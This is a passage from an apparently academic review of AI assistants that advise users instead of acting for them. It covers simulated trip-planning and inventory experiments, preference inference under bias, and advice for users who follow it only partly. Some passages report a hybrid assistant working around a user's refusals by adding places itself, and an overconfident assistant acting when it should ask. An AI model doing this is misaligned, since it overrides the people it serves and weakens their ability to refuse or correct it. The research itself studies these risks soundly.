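| Worst action automated | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Bad advice still leaves her about 0.009 worse off than no advice, because she sometimes wrongly judges the advised action to be better than her own and switches to it. Bad automation leaves her worse off by the whole 0.053, about six times as much. Good automation leaves her only 0.008 better off than good advice.

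Suppose the assistant picks the best action with some probability and otherwise picks the worst. Its advice is better than no help if it is right more than 19% of the time. Automation is better than no help only above 53%, and better than advice only above 85%. As in the off-switch game with an error-prone user, an assistant that is sure enough of what the user wants has a reason to act instead of advising, at least if reward is all that counts.

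These figures depend heavily on how well the user compares two options in the second stage. If she were no better at this than at picking from the full set, with both temperatures at 2, the worst advice would bring her down to 0.029 instead of 0.044. With higher stakes, bad advice does almost no harm. At values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the original temperatures, she practically never switches to the worst action. The model makes the same generous assumption as the off-switch game, that people err less when more is at stake, and this builds in part of the safety of advice. If real people sometimes accept disastrous suggestions, a simulation with these users won't show it.

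The example also assumed that she sees the values correctly. Suppose instead that she has them backwards, and believes the worst action is worth 0.10 and the best is worth 0. Without advice she gets 0.047. If the assistant recommends the worst action, she can still refuse, but she has no reason to because she thinks it's the best one. She takes it 87% of the time and gets 0.008, which isn't much better than automation.

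### What a refusal reveals

An assistant that attributes every refusal to the user's tastes will misread anyone with a bias. In another invented example, a naval museum is a kilometre from a traveller's route, and a smaller harbour museum is just around the corner from the route. The assistant considers three kinds of traveller equally likely. The first likes ships and considers the whole city, the second likes ships but never considers anything over 500 metres away, and the third has no interest in ships. Their probabilities of accepting a recommendation are 90%, 0% and 10% for the naval museum, and 90%, 90% and 10% for the harbour museum.

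The traveller refuses the naval museum and then accepts the harbour museum. Bayes' rule gives:

| | At the start | After the refusal | After the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes ships, considers the whole city | 33% | 5% | 8% |
| Likes ships, ignores distant sights | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| No interest in ships | 33% | 45% | 8% |

After the refusal, the assistant thinks it almost equally likely that she likes ships or that she doesn't. The second answer settles the question, because the two remaining explanations predict different replies. An assistant that didn't know about the 500-metre habit would have started with only two kinds of traveller. After the refusal, it would have been 90% sure that she had no interest in ships, and would probably have moved on to art galleries without trying the harbour museum.

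An assistant that assumed everyone has the habit would learn nothing about ships from the refusal, and it would never send an open-minded traveller across town. De Peuter and Kaski found in simulation that inferring the bias worked better than either assumption.

### Looking ahead to the reply

So a suggestion can be worth making even if the user is likely to reject it. To account for this, the assistant plans with a tree search, which simulates many possible futures and averages the results. The first branches of the tree are the pieces of advice the assistant could give now. Each splits into the ways the trip could change in response, and each of those splits into the advice the assistant could give next.

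Each pass through the tree starts with the assistant drawing one possible user, a combination of ω and θ, from its current belief. For the rest of that pass, it treats this user as the real one. At each level it chooses the advice with the highest value of

average score so far + *c* √(log *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of times the search has reached this point, *n* is the number of times it has tried this advice there, and *c* controls how much it explores. The second term favours advice that it has rarely tried. The user model then supplies a reply, the trip changes, and the assistant scores the change with the sampled user's own reward function. At the end of the pass, it updates the averages along the path. For the day trip it makes 750,000 passes and then gives the advice with the highest average.

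The assistant needs no separate bonus for learning about the user. Suppose the search tries suggesting the naval museum to 300 sampled travellers, 100 of each kind, and 10, 100 and 90 of them refuse. Only these 200 travellers continue down the "refused" branch, and half of them ignore distant sights, the same share that Bayes' rule gave. The search therefore finds follow-up advice that suits people who would have refused, and different advice for the 100 who accepted. When a suggestion separates users, the advice after it fits them better, which raises the suggestion's own score. A suggestion that everybody accepts leaves the mixture of users unchanged, so it gets no such increase.

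De Peuter and Kaski adapted this search from Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo Planning, an earlier method for problems where the reward is known but the effects of actions are not. They changed it to sample the reward function as well. They rejected Thompson sampling, a simpler alternative in which the assistant draws one possible user and advises as if certain that this is the real user. Its advice would vary too much from one draw to the next. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, later confirmed in a small simulation that looking two steps ahead helped only if the planner also accounted for how the first reply would change its belief.

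For the day trip, the search looks only two suggestions ahead, so it considers how what it learns from one suggestion could improve the next but ignores any later use of that knowledge. Even so, it took about ten hours of processor time per simulated trip on average. A traveller waiting for an answer would need a much faster version.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate biases from goals

In the museum example, the assistant could tell a bias from a lack of interest because its list contained just three kinds of traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such a list. They gave the observer every advantage and assumed that it already knew what the person would do in every situation. The observer then has to split this behaviour into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the process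 that turns rewards into actions, biases included. The two must together reproduce the person's policy π:

*p*(*R*) = π.

Many pairs of planner and reward function fit the traveller's behaviour. She may want nothing and behave this way whatever her rewards are. She may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational, always picking the worst option, and hate every place she visits. All three accounts correctly predict each of her actions, so watching her for longer can't eliminate any of them. Any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces her behaviour. An assistant that settles on one of these reward functions and maximises it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

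Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The silly explanations add little to a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to include, so they are among the shortest available. The true one is probably much longer. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of such effects, and why this one seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, but they can't prove it because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. They do show that reversing both the planner and the reward gives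 an explanation about as simple as the original.

De Peuter and Kaski's softmax rule has this ambiguity. The temperature and the Q-values enter the formula only as a product, so a user with a negative temperature who hates the options she picks would make the same choices as a sensible user who likes them. The model allows only positive temperatures, which rules out the first user. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative". It defines what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation could establish it.

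Some other ambiguities do less damage, because an assistant that gets them wrong can still recommend the right trip. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning from people's travel decisions, points out that a larger reward can look the same as a smaller one with less noise. In the softmax rule, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even if a person follows the softmax rule exactly, her behaviour leaves open an adjustment to the reward that depends only on the states she passes through. For example, adding a bonus for arriving in a state and taking it back when she leaves doesn't change her choices.

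So the theorem shows that AI-Advised Decision-making relies on what its designers put in, not that it fails. They supply the family of reward functions, the list of biases and the form of the user model. The realistic danger is that the assistant mistakes a bias for a taste, which is a milder error than concluding that the traveller hates her holiday. If she has a bias that isn't on the list, the assistant has to explain her behaviour some other way, and her tastes will often be the only candidate. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also warns that when a model leaves something out, the learned reward can absorb a person's beliefs and constraints. Well-chosen suggestions can't supply a missing explanation, because they only help the assistant decide between those already on its list.

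The same theorem applies to people, yet they judge each other's motives fairly well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents models that infer what someone likes while allowing for false beliefs and later abandoned plans. Human participants who saw the same choices also explained some of them as systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that researchers should look for the smallest set that works.

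A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the assistant makes the right assumptions about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole who could reach either of two rewards by risking a fall. A rational person walks away whichever reward she prefers, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist makes the mistake of risking the fall and heads for the reward she values more, so an assistant that knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her route.

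### More realistic users

De Peuter and Kaski say that their method doesn't depend on this particular user model, and that nobody is likely to build a perfect model of people. They didn't test what happens when the form of the model is wrong. Their group has since worked on replacements.

The softmax rule was the first part to be criticized. In 2024, *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, described a known way in which the rule misrepresents how people choose. Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, the London trip without the coffee, can raise the share who choose London with coffee to, say, 40%, even though nobody should want the new option. This is impossible under the softmax rule, because a new option can only take choices away from the others.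 The effect matters for an adviser because each suggestion changes the set of options the user is comparing.

Their replacement assumes that people want to choose the best option but can't see its value clearly. People have a noisy impression of how good each option is overall, and noisy comparisons of single features, such as which hotel is cheaper. They combine these clues as well as they can. For example, a trip to London with coffee clearly beats the same trip without it, which is some evidence that the trip with coffee is a good one. The exact calculation is too slow for learning preferences, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it.

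The new model predicted held-out choices better than the softmax rule on all four sets of real human choices, which covered hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. An extended version did best or tied for best on three, while an older model that learns such effects from data did best on cars. The voting districts allowed a more direct test of whether a model had found what people value, because participants had picked the more compact of two districts and separate groups had ranked whole sets. The values inferred with the softmax rule agreed with those rankings at 0.16, and the new model's at 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Both models were fitted to the same choices, so the data already contained most of the information that the softmax rule missed.

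However, these people chose between options without advice, so the comparison supports a better first stage for the user model but doesn't show how people decide whether to switch to a recommendation. The new model also works only for sets of a fixed size, which makes it awkward to use for a traveller whose options change as her trip fills up.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, studied a different weakness, forgetfulness. Someone may search odd places for a lost phone because she misremembers where she last had it, and her search looks irrational to anyone who doesn't know that. In the paper's model, the user's memories decay, and she forms a belief about the world from what remains and acts sensibly on it. The assistant watches her and estimates how fast she forgets and what she currently believes. It has to know the surroundings and the general form of the forgetting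 in advance, so it too relies on the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs.

The test was a simulated maze in which the user sees an object in one room and has to remember it to walk to the matching end of a corridor. The assistant could accurately estimate how good a simulated user's memory was from fewer than 100 observed steps. Based on that estimate, it could give a forgetful user direct advice on where to go and a user with a better memory just a hint about what she had seen.

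## The trip-planning and inventory experiments

De Peuter and Kaski tested AI-Advised Decision-making in two experiments with simulated users instead of people. These users chose their actions by the same two-stage rule that the assistant used to predict them. The experiments can therefore show whether advice works better than automation for users who follow this rule, but not whether people follow it.

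### Planning a day out

In each run of the trip experiment, a program scattered 100 places around a starting point, most of them within two or three kilometres. Each place had an admission price, a visiting time of about half an hour and, on average, two of 20 possible topics. The simulated traveller cared about six of the topics on average. Her enjoyment of a visit was its length multiplied by the share of the place's topics that she cared about, so an hour at a place with two topics, one of which she liked, counted as 30 enjoyed minutes. The value of the whole trip was

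value = (enjoyed minutes / 720) × willingness to pay.

The day was limited to 720 minutes (12 hours). Once a trip ran over that limit, the traveller could only remove places. Her willingness to pay stayed near 1 while the total admission price was low and dropped towards 0 once the total passed her personal limit. Walking took up her time but carried no other penalty.

About half of the travellers ignored any place more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski call this an anchoring bias, after the tendency of human designers to resist large changes to a design.

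Each of the experiment's 75 runs had a new traveller and a new set of places, and every method helped that traveller once. De Peuter and Kaski compared the methods by how good the trip was after a given number of interactions, up to 30. An interaction was either an action the traveller took or a question she answered. The assistant's own changes didn't count, because altering a plan on a screen takes almost no effort.

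De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with four alternatives. In the first, the traveller planned alone. In the second, which I'll call learn-then-automate, the assistant watched her plan for a while, estimated her tastes and biases, then discarded her plan and built a new one without her. In the third, the assistant asked her to choose between pairs of complete trips, picking the pairs it expected to learn most from, and then built a trip. In the fourth, partial automation, the assistant normally acted by itself but could hand any single decision back to her. When it did, she decided without advice, and the assistant learned from her choice. They meant partial automation to represent assistance games.

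From 18 interactions onward, travellers with an adviser had significantly better trips than those with any of the four alternatives. A hybrid assistant, which could give advice or change the plan directly, did significantly better than all four from 8 interactions onward. The pure adviser took more interactions to outperform them because every trip started empty and only the traveller could add to it, while an automating assistant could fill the day before the traveller had done anything.

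In another 50 runs, the travellers had no anchoring bias, and the assistant knew this. Advice then did better than automation from 9 interactions onward. The bias had made advice less effective because a biased traveller refuses good suggestions that an automating assistant would put in the plan.

In Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity*, De Peuter estimated that AI assistance saves about a third of the designer's effort in this task. That figure is a third of a simulated designer's decisions, and people may find some decisions more tiring than others. Comparing two complete day trips probably takes longer than judging one museum, yet each counts as one interaction. The adviser's user also has to think of her own option before considering the suggestion.

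The comparison is also a little unfair to automation because the traveller can't change the plan once either of the learning assistants takes over. A real trip planner could show her the finished day and let her swap a museum or two before she booked anything.

### Managing an inventory

Mistakes are harder to undo in the second experiment. A simulated manager makes three products over 50 steps. At every step, she decides how much of each to make, up to 12 units in total, before she knows the demand. She earns a profit on what she sells and pays to store what she doesn't. If she runs out, she also pays a penalty, because disappointed customers may not come back.

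The manager knows the profits and costs, which make up her reward function, and the assistant has to infer them. Both know how likely each level of demand is, but the manager can't plan with a whole range of possibilities. She uses a single figure for each product:

expected demand = average + θ × standard deviation.

If θ is positive, she is an optimist and tends to make too much, and if it is negative, she is a pessimist and tends to run out. When demand averages 2 units with a standard deviation of 1, an optimist with θ = 1.5 plans for 3.5 units.

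De Peuter and Kaski ran this experiment 20 times. They left out the assistant that asks questions first, because a manager has to start producing straight away. They also added an automating assistant that knew the true reward function, to measure the best that automation could do. The table gives the average total reward with its standard error, and the number of steps in which the user made the decision.

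| | Total reward | Steps decided by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 ± 7.6 | 0 |
| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 | 50 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 ± 8.3 | varies |
| Learn-then-automate (best version) | 165.6 ± 9.0 | 10 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 ± 8.7 | 0 |
| Unaided user | 123.7 ± 11.7 | 50 |

Advice was significantly better than every method that lacked the true reward function. It closed about 97% of the gap between the unaided manager and the assistant that knew exactly what she wanted. Advice worked well because it combined the manager's knowledge of what a lost sale cost her with the assistant's ability to plan for uncertain demand.

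If the manager cared enough about saving effort to make few decisions or none, automation worked best, with the assistant acting immediately on its initial beliefs. From 19 interactions onward, the hybrid did best, until advice alone overtook it at 50, when the manager had made every decision herself.

The result for partial automation is odd because this assistant never consulted the manager. It earned 163.1 points without learning anything about her, 39 more than she earned alone. De Peuter and Kaski had chosen the ranges of costs so that storage was usually cheaper than lost business and profits easily covered both. The assistant therefore started with a fair estimate of her goal. Not knowing the exact goal lowered its score by 24.5 points, from 187.6, so this is a rather mild test of value misalignment.

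It probably never consulted her because it could only hand her the whole decision, and she decides badly alone. The off-switch game is about the choice between acting and proposing an action, and only the hybrid assistant had that choice in the two experiments.

### What inferring the bias added

De Peuter and Kaski also tested advisers that assumed a bias instead of inferring it. In the trip experiment, one version assumed that no traveller had the anchoring bias and another that all of them did. Both did significantly worse than the standard adviser, but only after 11 interactions. Before that, the assumption made no difference, because there were still good places close to the route and the adviser recommended those first anyway.

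In the inventory experiment, the standard adviser scored 185.5 points, compared with 179.9 for a version that assumed every manager was an optimist, 175.5 for one that assumed no bias and 173.3 for one that assumed every manager was a pessimist. These differences are small but statistically significant. Even the worst version scored higher on average than learn-then-automate, which did infer the bias, so part of the benefit of advice doesn't depend on understanding the user's mistakes.

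In the trip experiment, the assistant could tell whether a traveller had the anchoring bias with 95% accuracy after only two interactions, but it had only two possibilities to distinguish and knew exactly what each would look like. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who knows less may never find out whether a user is biased. In its model, a user tries several options repeatedly to find out which works best, and an observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose she notices every success but mistakes one failure in five for a success. An option that works 50% of the time then looks to her as if it works 60% of the time. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of a user who makes no such mistakes and has an option that really works 60% of the time, so watching her for longer doesn't help.

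The inventory assistant avoids a similar problem because De Peuter and Kaski gave it the true demand figures. Without those figures, it would have trouble telling an optimistic manager from an unbiased one who faces higher demand.

Biechy and colleagues also found that an observer can expose confirmation bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This method is much more disruptive than suggesting a museum, since the observer has to spoil the user's results to learn about her.

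### What the hybrid gives up

An assistant that only advises can't change anything unless the user acts. This guarantee is narrow, because she may still act on bad advice, but the hybrid doesn't offer even that. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that the user can't interrupt the hybrid when it automates badly. The hybrid decides when she gets a turn. In the trip experiment, she could in principle use that turn to remove a place she disliked, but in the inventory experiment, a manager can't recover the money spent on unsold stock.

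In the trip experiment, the hybrid used its ability to automate to add places to the empty plan before making its first suggestion. This put more of the city within 500 metres of the route, and biased travellers accepted the first suggestion more often than they did with a pure adviser. The hybrid could also add a distant place itself if it expected the traveller to refuse it. In the 50 runs without biased travellers, being able to automate gave the hybrid no significant advantage.

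Much of the hybrid's gain therefore came from working around refusals. That was fine in the simulation, where De Peuter and Kaski had defined the refusals as mistakes. The traveller's reward function didn't account for tired feet, so she could never have a good reason to avoid a distant place that was worth the time. A real traveller might refuse the same places because of a bad knee, and an assistant with this model would attribute her refusals to bias and work around them too.

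In the inventory experiment, the hybrid, which could act as well as advise, earned 10.5 points less than the adviser. Because the hybrid could do everything the adviser could, an ideal planner with accurate beliefs would have done at least as well in its place. Perhaps the search worked less well with a longer list of options. Or the hybrid may have been too sure of what the manager wanted and acted when it should have asked, as an overconfident assistant does in the off-switch game. De Peuter and Kaski don't investigate which it was.

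### Why wrong guesses did little damage

De Peuter and Kaski attribute the adviser's better results mostly to the traveller's freedom to refuse. If an automating assistant is wrong about her tastes, the mistake goes into the plan, whereas if an adviser is wrong, she will usually ignore the advice. The adviser also estimated her tastes slightly more accurately than the automating assistants did, but the researchers think the difference was too small to explain the results.

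The trip-planning data give some support to the idea that an assistant with misaligned values does less harm when it advises instead of acting. The assistant's list of possible travellers almost never included the real one, so it could only pick the nearest match. Later in the trip, all the assistants were confident in their estimates but still quite wrong. This is a real form of misalignment, and the trips were better when the assistant could only advise the user.

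A second comparison supports the same conclusion. De Peuter and Kaski counted every change to the plan, whoever made it, and gave the learn-then-automate assistant 30 observations of the traveller before the count began. That assistant was ahead at first, but the adviser, which started with no observations, overtook it after about 10 changes.

De Peuter and Kaski tracked how often users accepted advice, but not how many bad suggestions they turned down. The acceptance rate rose over the first five interactions as the assistant's estimates improved, held steady until about the tenth and then fell. By then most of the good places were already in the plan, and users became less likely to accept even random suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski use the acceptance rate as a sign of how good the advice was, on the grounds that "we know that our agent model will reject poor advice". They know this because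 they built the users that way, so it can't also count as evidence that users protect themselves by refusing bad advice.

### How much the simulated users help

The design of the simulated travellers favours an adviser. De Peuter and Kaski tuned the travellers' reliability so that they needed help but were still good enough to benefit from it. They also assumed that the travellers were ten times as sensitive to differences in value when comparing two options as when choosing from the full list.

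This assumption matters more than one might think. Take the earlier example of a user whose three options are worth 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and who earns 0.053 on average without advice. Suppose her assistant knows nothing and recommends one of the three at random. Averaging over the three suggestions, she now earns 0.065, about 22% more. If she is no better at comparing than at choosing from the full list, the benefit disappears completely and she earns 0.053 again. (This holds for any number of options. With equal temperatures, the two-stage choice is a step in a standard sampling method that leaves softmax probabilities unchanged.)

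So a user of this kind benefits even from uninformed advice, because it gives her a second option and she is good at picking the better one. Including an assistant that gave random advice in the experiments would have shown how much of the adviser's lead came from this effect alone.

Even these users don't reliably refuse bad advice. A half-hour visit that suits a traveller perfectly adds about 0.04 to the value of a cheap trip. If she has thought of such a visit and the assistant suggests an equally long one that doesn't interest her, she prefers the useless suggestion about 30% of the time with typical settings (β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 20). She may then reject it when she compares it with leaving the plan unchanged. Advice can still work well because no single visit matters much and she can remove a place later.

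De Peuter and Kaski say that they tested only errors in the reward function, not in the user model. There were small exceptions. The assistant assumed that every traveller had β₁ = 2, although the true values ranged from 1 to 4, and this did no harm. The advisers that assumed the wrong bias also had a slightly wrong user model. But no assistant was tested with a user who made decisions in a different way from the one it expected.

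The errors in the reward function were also fairly harmless. The assistant might have the wrong topics or price limit, but it always took into account topics and prices, which were what mattered. Milli and colleagues found that an assistant does much more damage when its reward function leaves out something the user cares about. A traveller who knows about her knee could still refuse the lighthouse, so advice might well work better than automation here too, but the experiments don't test this. De Peuter and Kaski also didn't deliberately give an assistant a badly wrong goal, which would have shown how much harm refusal prevents as misalignment grows.

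### Evidence from other kinds of user

In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) looked at what happens when the assistant misjudges the user. Their simulated user moves around a grid towards a target, and landmarks attract or repel her on the way. The assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated how often she would follow its suggestions. In the simplest version of their model, the user accepts advice with a fixed probability regardless of its quality, so she can refuse advice but is no more likely to refuse bad advice than good.

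There is also evidence that training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user can make it worse. For their Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with recordings of real ones. One builder, which approximately followed the softmax rule, had finished 79% of the house after three minutes, while real people had finished 25%. This builder and another that acted only to gain reward also produced the assistants that worked least well with the other simulated builders. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers are much less capable, so they may not have the same fault, but nobody has compared them with recordings of real people planning a trip.

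Later work from the same group hasn't filled this gap. In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 simulations, users again responded according to the model the assistant used for planning.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) found that language models were poor substitutes for human participants. It compared them with 50 people in an earlier experiment who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When an answer about college mathematics began in an unsure tone, people relied on it 15% of the time. One language model did so 83% of the time, and three others never did. The model that came closest overall still missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. These were open models from 2024. Today's models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against people first. *Lost in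 Simulation* (2026) reports that users played by language models are also more polite than real users and ask more questions.

Real people may be worse at refusing suggestions than the simulated travellers. In a study of 248 people who used AI agents for everyday tasks, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that users easily misjudged how far to trust plans that seemed plausible. De Peuter and Kaski's travellers can't be misled in the same way, because they respond only to what they think a place would add to the trip, however convincing the suggestion sounds.

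## Correct recommendations that can leave the user worse off

A convincing suggestion does harm when the assistant is wrong. But an assistant can also leave the user worse off than if it had given no advice, even when it knows exactly what she wants and recommends exactly the right actions. This can happen when she follows only some of its advice.

Researchers describe such a user with a mixture model. At each step she follows the advice with probability α, which is her adherence. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway, which is her fallback policy. The policy she actually carries out is

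π(actual) = α × π(advised) + (1 − α) × π(fallback).

This user is as likely to refuse good advice as bad, which makes her a much cruder model than the user in De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, who compares each suggestion with her own idea. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet defend this simplification in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). People refuse advice for many reasons, such as distrusting algorithms or knowing something the algorithm doesn't. If the assistant can't observe the reason, refusals look random to it.

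For a single decision, the mixture does no harm when the advice is good. If the advised action is worth 6 and the fallback 4, she gets between 4 and 6 on average. The mixture can do harm when one decision determines which decision she faces next.

### A good first step to the wrong place

Dieckow and Murena show the problem with an abstract two-step example, which is set here in the harbour city. The traveller can turn left along the promenade, which is worth 0.5 and ends her walk, or turn right and cross a causeway to an island. The crossing is worth 0. On the island the path forks, with a lighthouse worth 1 to the right and a mudflat worth −1 to the left. The best plan is to go right twice, which earns 1.

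On her own, she takes the promenade and gets 0.5. She doesn't know the island, so at the fork she would pick a path at random and get 0 on average. But she never goes to the fork, so her ignorance doesn't reduce what she gets.

Now an assistant that knows the island recommends going right both times. With probability 1 − α she ignores the first recommendation and gets her usual 0.5. With probability α she crosses the causeway. At the fork, she follows the second recommendation with probability α and reaches the lighthouse. Otherwise she picks at random and averages 0. So being on the island is worth α to her, and the whole walk is worth

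(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α = (1 − α)/2 + α².

This is less than 0.5 for every adherence between 0 and 0.5. The lowest point is at α = 0.25, where she gets 0.4375.

Both recommendations were correct, and the one at the fork can only help her. But following the one at the harbour takes her from a place where her habits work to one where they don't. With an adherence of 0.25, she then has a 75% chance of ignoring the advice she now depends on. Adherence this low is plausible. In one field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time.

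An assistant that steered her the whole way would have earned her 1, so her freedom to refuse advice is part of the problem here. That freedom would protect her if she used it with foresight. If she knew how badly she would choose on the island and how rarely she takes advice, she would value the crossing at 0.25 and stay on the promenade. The user in the mixture model doesn't think ahead like this, and neither does a real traveller who overestimates her sense of direction.

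### Choosing advice for someone who won't always take it

Ordinary planning looks for the policy with the highest return if the user follows it to the letter. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the advice that maximises

R(α × π(advised) + (1 − α) × π(fallback)),

where R is the expected total reward, with rewards counting for less the later they arrive. They call this an adherence-aware MDP.

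It turns out to be no harder to solve than an ordinary MDP. Suppose the assistant recommends action *a* in state *s*. The probability that the user ends up in state *s′* is

P′(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = α P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) + (1 − α) Σ π(*b* | *s*) P(*s′* | *s*, *b*),

where π is her fallback policy and the sum runs over everything she might do by herself. The rewards blend in the same way. The assistant can therefore treat "recommend *a*" as an action with these mixed consequences and apply any standard planning method. The result is one fixed recommendation for each state. (De Peuter and Kaski's planner uses a formula of the same form, with a more detailed user model in place of the coin toss, so their adviser also allows for refusals.)

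On the walk, recommending the promenade is worth 0.5 and recommending the island is worth (1 − α)/2 + α². An assistant that plans this way recommends the island only if α is above 0.5. It recommends the promenade to a traveller with an adherence of 0.25, even though the lighthouse is the better destination.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how much an assistant can lose by ignoring adherence, using a five-state example that they liken to a doctor and a new treatment. The old treatment, managed in the doctor's usual way, brings the patient to a stable condition worth 1 in every later period. The new treatment adds a one-off benefit of 0.1 and then leads to the same stable condition, but only with the right follow-up. The doctor isn't used to the new treatment and, left to herself, would choose a follow-up that leads to 0 in every later period. The algorithm recommends the new treatment with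 the right follow-up. It would also recommend a bad follow-up for the old treatment, which doesn't matter as long as nobody is on the old treatment.

Suppose each period counts 99% as much as the one before. By Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula, the doctor earns 98.01 without advice and 98.11 if she follows every recommendation. If she follows 99% of them, she earns only 96.17, and at 90% she earns 80.46. She is risking a permanent loss for a one-time gain of 0.1. The loss grows without limit as later periods come to count almost as much as the present. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount, there is a problem in which optimal advice leaves the user worse off than no advice by at least that amount.

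The worst case may not be typical, and the losses in the paper's simulations are smaller. In one simulation, a worker decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out, and by habit he never repairs it. The ordinary optimal advice is still best if he follows at least 88% of it. If he follows less, it can earn up to 13% less than advice adjusted for his adherence.

In the other, a patient moves between five stages of illness and the doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose. The optimal policy is a low dose in the two mildest stages and a high dose in the rest. If the doctor habitually gives everyone a low dose, advice that ignores adherence does up to 6.5% worse than the best possible advice. The loss is at most 1% if she habitually gives a medium dose, and almost zero if she gives a high one. So the loss depends at least as much on what the user does when she refuses advice as on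 how often she refuses it. A user who loses 6.5% may still be better off than without an assistant, since the loss is measured against the best possible advice.

The problem also disappears when decisions don't affect which situation comes next. For example, if a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, the assistant should recommend the best decision for each one, however often the doctor follows its advice. Ignoring the advice leaves that patient worse off but doesn't change which patients the doctor sees next.

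### When partial adherence beats both parties

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet then change one number in the five-state example, so that the follow-up that led to 0 in every later period now leads to 2. The doctor would now choose the better follow-up to the new treatment, but she never starts anyone on it. The algorithm recommends the new treatment and then the weaker follow-up.

The doctor alone still earns 98.01, and following the algorithm's plan perfectly earns her 98.11. If she follows half of its recommendations, however, she earns about 147, because their combined choices happen to lead to the better follow-up half the time. People hope for this kind of benefit when they let a human expert make the final decision.

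The example depends on the algorithm being wrong. An optimal plan would start the new treatment, use the doctor's follow-up and earn about 196. If either party's policy is already optimal, no mixture of the two can beat it. The example still shows that refusing advice can protect a user from a flawed adviser, even when she refuses at random, as long as her own habits are good in the situations the advice leads to.

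### Refusals at the worst moments

Real users' refusals depend on the situation, and may come exactly when advice matters most. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention doctors who might overlook an algorithm's recommendations when a patient is in critical condition. To allow for this, they imagine an opponent who chooses how likely the user is to follow the advice in every state and at every moment, limited only by a minimum probability of α.

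Ordinary optimal advice does even worse against this opponent in the walk example. With α = 0.25, the opponent makes the traveller follow the recommendation to cross the causeway every time, but the one at the fork only a quarter of the time. She gets 0.25, compared with 0.4375 when coin tosses decide whether she follows each recommendation and 0.5 on her own.

The opponent can't do more harm than coin tosses when the advice is adherence-aware. Once the assistant has planned for refusals, the action it recommends in each state is at least as good as the user's fallback, so following more of the advice never hurts her. The most harmful thing the opponent can do is keep her adherence at α everywhere, which is the case the assistant already planned for. The same recommendations are therefore optimal against both the opponent and coin tosses, and guarantee the same return.

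The assistant therefore needs only a safe lower estimate of the user's adherence to ensure that she does no worse than she would alone. But a low estimate can rule out advice that would have helped her more. An assistant that assumes an adherence of 0.4 keeps the traveller on the promenade, where she gets 0.5. If she would have followed 80% of its advice, she could have had 0.74.

The lower estimate also has to hold in every state. Suppose a traveller always crosses the causeway when told to but never listens at the fork. She follows half of the advice she hears, but she averages 0. The opponent decides when she refuses advice but not what she does afterwards, so the assistant still has to know her fallback policy, or at least a range of policies that includes it.

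A different way out is to have the user accept or refuse the plan as a whole. If she decides once and sticks to it, she gets the full value of the plan with probability α and her usual result otherwise. On the walk that is 0.5 + α/2, which is never below 0.5. The best plan is then the best advice again, whatever her adherence. The table compares the three designs (figures are rounded):

| Adherence | Optimal advice at each step | Adherence-aware advice at each step | Optimal plan, accepted or refused as a whole |
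|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whole plans look best, but the comparison assumes she accepts one as readily as a single step. By accepting one, she also gives up the chance to change her mind at the fork, which is a large part of what advice was supposed to preserve.

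### Finding out how often the user listens

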